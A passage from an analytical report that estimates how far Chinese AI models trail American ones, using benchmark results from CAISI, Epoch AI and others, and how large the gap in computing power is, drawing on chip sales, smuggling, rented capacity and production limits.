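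The lag is hard to see in the mathematics and science scores. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each. But scores on these tests are close to the maximum. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is about one problem. If V4 Pro solves a task 97% of the time, a model with 14 times the odds of success would solve it 99.8% of the time, and a test made up of such tasks can't distinguish the two models.

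V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by more on PortBench, an unpublished test written by CAISI, than on SWE-Bench Verified. In PortBench, a model rewrites a working command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI scores the result by how many hidden checks the new program passes. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models repair known faults in popular programs, they scored 74% and 81%.

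A developer can inflate a model's score on a public test, deliberately or by accident. The model's training data may include web pages with the questions and answers (testers call this contamination), or the developer may keep adjusting the model until its score rises. This could explain why V4 Pro is so much further behind on PortBench than on SWE-Bench. It can't explain the whole table, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Several of the tests with the largest gaps require a model to work through a long task with software tools, so the type of task may matter as much as whether the test is public.

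DeepSeek's technical report implies a shorter lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The two-month and eight-month estimates differ mainly because the two benchmark suites contain different tests. A faulty installation of the model is an unlikely cause, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

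### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Some of the improvement since V4 Pro may come from a change in the tests, because the GLM-5.2 results cover four subject areas and leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been far behind. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro scored 43.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

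CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed it roughly between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's own wording for the instructions, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

An earlier test shows the same pattern. CAISI (2025) evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. It scored 93% on SMT 2025, against 92% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4, which was already more than five months old. Chinese developers have thus matched American mathematics scores within months several times, but have taken longer to catch up on extended software tasks.

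### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To measure the lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and counts the time since an American model first scored higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to late 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the release of the first better Chinese model in May 2024.

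A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. The average therefore includes the long waits between Chinese releases, which a comparison on release day leaves out.

Epoch AI later estimated that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was on average four months behind the best closed model. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American models are closed, so this comparison overlaps a great deal with the one between Chinese and American models.

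The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must instead have the higher central estimate, the average lag is six months. Over the same five months of data, the average gap was eight points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so an eight-point gap amounts to a lag of nearly seven months.

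Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 are recent enough to calculate lags for individual Chinese models, which the table does in two ways. The day count starts when an American model first scored more than one point above the Chinese model. The trend-line lag starts when Epoch AI's fitted line for the frontier reached the Chinese model's score. Both end on the Chinese model's release date.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Index score | Lag by day count (months) | Lag by trend line (months) |
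|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May | 153.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Small differences in score can change a lag by months, because the American frontier advances in steps. V4 Pro's lag is 6.5 months only with the one-point allowance. Without it, the count starts with GPT-5 in August 2025 and the lag is 8.5 months, almost the same as CAISI's estimate. For Kimi K3, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points. Its lag by day count is more than five months at the lower end and less than three at the upper end.

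Qwen3.7-Max scored higher than GLM-5.2 and came out a month earlier, so the best Chinese model in June was probably less far behind than CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 suggests.

Each month of lag also represents more progress than it used to. Before reasoning models, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by six points a year. Kimi K3 was about five points below Claude Fable 5, the top American model at the time. The frontier took about ten months to rise that much at the old pace, but takes between four and five at the new one. The blogger thezvi likewise writes in *On Kimi K3* that the model is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now." He estimates that it is at least four months behind, and most likely six.

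### Why percentages look so small

Other analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the American lead at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, also uses percentages, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had shrunk to around 3%, "the lowest on record".

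A percentage lead means little on a scale without a natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every CAISI rating would leave the odds of solving each task unchanged, but it would cut GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro from 37% to 20%. The gap between these two models also varies from one organization's scale to another. The table includes the Intelligence Index from *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

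| Scale | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap as a share of GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 158.7 | 149.2 | 6% |
| Artificial Analysis | 60 | 52 | 13% |
| CAISI | 1,260 | 800 | 37% |

The AI Index takes its percentage from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. The leading models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points. With that lead, users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Voters mostly judge everyday requests, on which several models may do equally well, so a model with a small lead on Arena can still have a large one on PortBench.

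Arena's results also vary by task. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Axios based the headline of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) partly on this result. On Epoch AI's broader index, K3 was still four to five months behind.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Independent testers agree that Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its index in July. In the same evaluation, K3 improved unevenly on Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6. It answered 46% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, up from 33%. But its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes up an answer when it can't give a correct one, rose from 39% to 51%.

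CAISI's published assessment of K3 covers only cyber skills, where the model was well behind the American leaders (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its British partner, the AI Security Institute, had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The estimate of four to seven months agrees well with the lags calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

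Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Moonshot built it on the same base as K3 and improved it mainly with more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points and ranked it fourth (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3.1 Pro also overtook the latest models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). By this index, the best Chinese model was briefly level with or ahead of most of the leading American models.

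Comparisons over time are harder because Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index. According to Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd*, Kimi K3 scored 57 points in July but only 44 in October. Comparing K3's July score with K3.1 Pro's October score would therefore suggest that Moonshot's model had got worse, even though K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3 on the October version of the index.

By early December K3.1 Pro's score had fallen to 46 or 47, and the leading closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Another revision probably explains the lower score, but it doesn't by itself explain why the gap grew from three points to 11 or more. Newer American models are the likely reason.

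The same article cites a separate measure, the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model 93 days after that model's release. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5. Amazon faces no export controls, so a lag of several months is not in itself evidence of a chip shortage.

Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%. This suggests that Moonshot did not inflate its figure, though developers know Terminal-Bench and can prepare for it. A general test by CAISI with unpublished tasks would be more informative. Some forecasters expect the lag to grow, to as much as nine months according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

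### The dispute over unpublished tests

Developers criticized CAISI's result for V4 Pro, and some found the model as good as American ones in their own work. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that a popular thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, called CAISI's work on DeepSeek "a hit piece". The critics argue that unpublished tests such as PortBench put open-weight models at a disadvantage because the models' developers cannot prepare for them. Outsiders also cannot inspect the tasks or repeat the test. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls through BIS, so it is not disinterested.

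CAISI replies that it committed to its whole suite of benchmarks in advance and chose none of them based on results. This answers the charge that it ran many tests and kept the ones on which DeepSeek did worst, but it doesn't show that the suite is balanced. A suite chosen in advance can still happen to favour long software tasks, in which American companies have invested heavily.

The complaint about preparation is weaker, since American developers are not supposed to see the unpublished tasks either. However, CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but reached the American models through cloud services, so those tasks passed through systems outside its control. In principle, a company could keep the tasks and learn from them, though this is only a possibility.

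Unpublished tests account for a good part of the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, but public tests also show one. In the table of V4 Pro's results, GPT-5.5 leads by an average of 20 percentage points if each subject area counts equally. Without the two unpublished tests, PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, its average lead is 13 points. Most of that comes from the cybersecurity test, on which CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample.

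Epoch AI's index offers stronger support for CAISI because it is compiled by a different team and relies mainly on public benchmarks. It gives V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5 150.0, so two organisations using different tests matched V4 Pro with the same American model. The comparison with GPT-5 doesn't depend on PortBench, though the critics may be right that PortBench exaggerates the difference between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

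Epoch AI also thinks its figures may understate the gap. It cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. If so, unpublished tests correct for this bias, and PortBench is a better guide than SWE-Bench for a buyer who needs a model for work that no benchmark covers.

Fixed test conditions can also affect the result. CAISI gave each model the same simple agent software and a limited number of tokens per task. This puts the models under the same conditions, but a model that needs more tokens to reach an answer may run out, and a model might score higher with its developer's own software. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably for reasons like these.

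### Unreleased models and borrowed chips

All of these estimates leave out models that developers keep in-house. Epoch AI says the leading closed developers do this for safety, commercial and competitive reasons, and Chinese developers may do it too. If an American company uses a model in-house for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company does so for one month, a measured lag of six months means the Chinese company is actually eight months behind.

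CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes results for one such model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, two points more than GPT-5.5, and 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. At least on these software tests, it was only slightly ahead of the best generally available models. This is a single case, and it doesn't show how models that no outsider has tested would perform.

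Test scores also don't show how much compute a model uses, which can differ greatly between models with equal scores. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. On a set of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 took about two and a half times as long per task as Claude Fable 5, because it worked in many steps, wrote more and ran at lower speed on Moonshot's own service. A developer with few chips can have enough compute to run a model this way on a benchmark of a few thousand tasks, but may not have enough to do so for millions of customers.

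CAISI's tests show even less about a developer's supply of chips, because CAISI didn't use the developers' chips. It downloaded the parameters of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran both models on rented Nvidia H200s and B200s, and GLM-5.2 on B300s as well. The results would have been much the same however many chips DeepSeek had left after training. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the small American model GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks for which it compared costs. That comparison relies on DeepSeek's list prices, which don't show how many customers the company can serve at those prices.

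## Counts of chips and computing power: how large the volume gap is

Test scores are a poor measure of chip supplies, so analysts have to count hardware to measure the compute volume lag, but chip companies seldom publish exact sales. Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from three to one to about fourteen to one, mostly because analysts include different things. The United States had about seven times as much computing power as China at the end of 2025, based on the chips located in each country, including smuggled ones. The chips made in 2026 are widening the gap.

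### How analysts count

Most counts start from sales. An analyst divides a designer's revenue from a chip by the chip's price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's imports of Nvidia's H20 at almost $18 billion. At about $12,000 each, that is 1.5 million chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five large designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. But sales records show only the first buyer, and a server sold to a company in Singapore may end up in Shenzhen. Sales totals also include chips that have not yet been installed or have burned out.

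Other analysts count components. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and output depends on whichever part runs out first. If a chip needs two dies and eight stacks, 3 million good dies and 8 million stacks yield only 1 million chips, even though there are enough dies for 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns parts to the quarter in which manufacturers used them, because finished chips come out later. Counting components works even for a secretive company such as Huawei, but it requires guesses about the share of dies that work, each designer's share of the supply and the number of parts in storage.

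Customs records can reveal chips that reached China indirectly, but customs categories usually combine AI servers with ordinary ones. The records also miss rented chips, which never enter China.

Researchers can use electrical power to check estimates of computing power at single sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI combines that figure with the efficiency of the chips it believes Huawei installed to estimate the site's computing power.

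Estimates of compute from power use can be badly wrong if the analyst assumes the wrong chip. Horinger has about 480,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives OpenAI 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 900,000 per gigawatt. Worldwide figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) imply up to 1.5 million per gigawatt. The figures may also differ in how much cooling and other overhead they include. Analysts may miss some sites altogether, since CSIS suggests that China could hide a data centre's power use beside an aluminium smelter or a large dam.

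Units cause errors too. CSIS compares a Chinese target of 300 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) with 2.21 million H100s at five American developers. It credits each H100 with 4 petaflops and finds a gap of about thirty to one. An H100 reaches that speed only when it uses 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. At the 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip used earlier, the American total is about 2,190 exaflops. If the Chinese target also refers to 16-bit operations, the gap is about seven to one.

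### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part estimate, gives the fullest breakdown. The supply-side part adds up four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
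| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

In the second part, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their workloads, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their results until both had finished. The match may still be luck, because the demand-side estimate relies on more guesswork and the supply-side range is wide.

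China's legal chip purchases are the best documented. It bought roughly 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. The H20s make up three quarters of these chips but only half of their computing power. The licences that the United States began to allow in December 2025 have added little so far. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calculates that the rules could allow as many as 2 million.

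### Huawei and the dies from Taiwan

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's count. Its chips, about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, equal about 700,000 H100s in computing power. Nine other Chinese designers supplied about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The largest of them, Alibaba's T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but together these equal only about 70,000 H100s.

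Huawei's chips are less domestic than this suggests. US rules bar the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but a Chinese proxy company ordered them on Huawei's behalf. In his RAND commentary, Heim estimates that Huawei obtained about 3 million dies, enough for about 1 million H100-equivalents. Blablová and Rahman give a figure of more than 2 million. They report that TSMC officially made the chips for the Chinese firm Sophgo, and that engineers who took apart an Ascend 910B found a matching design. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules.

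A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have supplied all of these, although Huawei also had dies from SMIC. Adding Heim's 1 million H100-equivalents to Huawei's chip output therefore counts the same dies twice.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling extrapolate from a small number of known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk treated these as 140,000 H100-equivalents and added 312,000 for 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the chips in the CNAS estimate had the computing power of only about 103,000 H100s, because about a third of them were A100s.

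Epoch AI makes its own estimate of smuggling from both ends of the trade, since every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. At the export end, it lists the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It subtracts an allowance for false or failed cases, then scales up the rest on the assumption that investigators have detected about a quarter of the traffic. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025.

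At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of grey-market vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, give a total of about 118,000 chips. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own imports, and for a larger trade in more powerful chips in 2025, Epoch AI reaches a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years. It blends this figure with its other estimate instead of adding them, because both describe the same chips. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

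The range is wide because both the alleged diversions and the assumed detection rate are uncertain. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the alleged diversions, one involving employees of the server maker Super Micro and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The Megaspeed entry consists of about 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without that case, the alleged diversions fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. But Grunewald also cites a press report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips to China, and it is unclear how far these overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. The assumed detection rate, which nobody has a good way to check, affects the estimate more than any single case.

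Researchers have therefore turned to records that don't depend on someone getting caught. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records to trace chips that universities bought or that passed through Southeast Asia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this one route could account for a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

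Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis report the largest estimate, 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips. That is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, or up to 2.3 million at the world average. Epoch AI's median may differ partly because its estimate stops at the end of 2025.

Nanos and colleagues use Chinese and Taiwanese trade statistics as their public evidence. The value of Taiwanese servers that China reports importing is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

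This mismatch alone proves only that the servers took an indirect route. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of them contain AI chips because servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average. They find at least $11 billion of trade in 2026. If all of it were $400,000 servers with eight chips each, that would be 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips. Licensed H200s might explain some of that, but 40,000 of them would fill only 5,000 such servers. The price evidence makes large-scale smuggling likely, but it supports a total far below 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues rely on private data for the rest, and believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

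### Rented chips

Rented capacity is the most uncertain part of China's supply. ChinaTalk added up the clusters that Chinese companies use abroad, most importantly one that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then scaled up the total to allow for sites it had missed. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound starts from the roughly 16 million that American cloud companies hold and subtracts what American AI developers rent, but nobody argues that Chinese companies rent all of the remainder.

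ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives a figure of 1 million for 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million for the end of 2027. That forecast dates from October, before the November 2026 rule restricted this kind of access.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This doubt seems misplaced, because the chips exchange data with one another inside the data centre during a run, and the researchers in Beijing only need to send instructions and receive results. A reader of the article pointed out that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

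Rented chips are easy to count twice. A chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle already appears in Oracle's holdings, so an analyst who credits it to China must subtract it from the American total. Adding smuggled chips to a count from customs data can also count them twice, because Chinese customs may already have recorded many of them as imports. Smuggled memory ends up inside Huawei's chips, so a count of those chips already includes it.

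### Why the ratios differ

CSIS's figure of 14.3 million accelerators against China's 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one, counts every chip equally. It was also a projection, and later counts are lower for each type of chip in China. CSIS expected China to have 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20-class chips and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends by the end of 2025. These add up to 4.6 million, although CSIS also gives the total as 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's figures for the same three groups are about 240,000, 1.5 million and 1.25 million.

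By ChinaTalk's figures, China has 3 million of these chips, which raises the ratio to almost five to one. Together they have the arithmetic speed of only 1.1 million H100s. If the average American chip is about as fast as an H100, the ratio in computing power is thirteen to one.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by owner, attributes just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies and over 70% to five American ones. Google alone held the equivalent of 5 million H100s. The count leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers.

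Adding the chips that the 5% figure leaves out explains most of the other estimates. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 5% is a little over 1 million. The smaller Chinese designers add 0.2 million and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling adds 0.66 million, which brings the total to 1.9 million, or just under 10% of the world's. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs and production data that about 10% of the AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The match suggests that the customs data already include many of the smuggled chips. Adding a million rented H100-equivalents raises China's share to about 15% and lowers the ratio to between four and five to one.

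The ratio of about six to one in Heim's chart fits within this range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 75% against 15% in a dataset of large clusters. More recent estimates tend to be higher. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one, and AI Frontiers puts it between nine and twelve to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives the largest figures, but they cover only chips made during 2026.

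| Estimate | Ratio of US to Chinese compute | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 3 | Chips, regardless of speed; projection for the end of 2025 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 5 | Large clusters in one dataset |
| RAND (Heim's chart) | 6.4 | Total compute capacity, early 2025 |
| Epoch AI, customs data | 7 | Compute located in each country |
| Parrack | 9 | Total compute, October 2026 |
| AI Frontiers | 9 to 12 | Total compute, 2026 |
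| Epoch AI, by owner | About 14 | Five US companies against legal Chinese holdings |
| IFP | 21 to 49 | Compute made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling |

The customs-based ratio of seven to one is the most useful single figure for comparing the hardware located in each side's territory. It probably overstates the gap in what each side can use, because it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent.

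Official Chinese figures are no higher. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops in 16-bit operations for June 2025 and a projection of 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year by the market research firm IDC. The projected total would be about 1.05 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for legal Chinese holdings.

These estimates are not fully independent of one another. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both based their smuggling models on the one by CNAS, and ChinaTalk took most of its chip sales figures from Epoch AI. CSIS used data from SemiAnalysis, as does Epoch AI for its forecasts of memory production, so an error by SemiAnalysis would affect several of the estimates.

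### Limits on Chinese production

How the ratio changes depends largely on how many chips China can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, its output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached nearly the same share using deliberately generous assumptions. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and 2 million in 2026. Huawei did make about 800,000 in 2025. The report still put the computing power of Huawei's output at only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

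Lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon, limits the speed of each chip. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and costs more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030.

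Multiple passes also make defects more likely. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. In a simple model with defects spread evenly, the share of working dies is e^(−*dA*), where *d* is the number of defects per unit area and *A* is the die area. If half of 665 mm² dies work, about 66% of 400 mm² dies do. These are roughly the die sizes in the Ascend 910C and its successor, the 950. Huawei probably made the dies smaller for this reason, although each one can do less computation as a result.

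Memory is currently the tightest limit. Before the controls of December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascends in its estimate for that year, 750,000 use slower memory instead of HBM, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China.

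SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, to increase the number of wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even then Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The share would be 3.2% if measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. By 2030, an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production might allow 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

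Immature software reduces what developers get out of the chips. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Software is also the limit that Chinese companies can most easily overcome without foreign equipment. As more of them use Ascends, they find faults that Huawei can fix. Meituan's long run on domestic chips suggests that the software has begun to improve in this way.

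A rough calculation shows how these limits affect the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. If China adds 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, 40,000 licensed H200s and 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) in 2026, its stock grows from 1.9 million to 3.3 million. If the United States receives 72% of Nvidia's output and no other chips, its stock grows from 14.4 million to 31 million. The ratio rises from between seven and eight to more than nine, which agrees with the estimates by Parrack and AI Frontiers. Including Google's and Amazon's chips would raise it further, and more smuggling or exports would lower it. IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage in newly made compute to between 1.2:1 and 6.7:1.

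### From a ratio to years

The formula introduced earlier gives the compute volume lag in years as ln *R* / ln *G*, where *R* is the ratio between the two stocks and *G* is the yearly growth factor of the rival's stock. The table lists the lag for several ratios and growth rates.

| Yearly growth of China's stock | *R* = 3 | *R* = 6.4 | *R* = 7.2 | *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (round figure) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
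| 3.3 (world average) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1.7 (China in 2026, from the sum above) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.4 (IDC projection to 2028) | 3.3 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The growth rate matters as much as the ratio. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a world average of 3.3 times a year, which applies to China only if its stock grows as fast as the world's. Epoch AI finds that the share of legal Chinese holdings has been falling, so they must be growing more slowly. The figure of 1.7 times a year covers only the sources in the sum, and including the smaller Chinese designers would raise it a little. At that rate, and with the customs-based ratio of 7.2, China needs between three and four years to reach the present American stock, while the IDC projection implies six years.

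Rented chips shorten the lag considerably. At a ratio of 4.5 and a growth factor of 2, the lag is just over two years. The growth factor is an assumption, and the November 2026 rule makes it hard to predict.

The gap can also be measured by how long ago the United States had as much compute as China has today. Here, *G* is the growth of the American stock. If that stock has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, a ratio of 7.2 puts China about 20 months behind. Anyone who quotes a lag in years should therefore say which of the two growth rates they used.

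### How the chips are used

These counts cannot show what Chinese companies do with their chips. The 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 are slightly more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI used. Epoch AI notes that a developer with 1 million could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. China therefore has enough raw computing power for a frontier training run, if one developer can gather enough of the chips.

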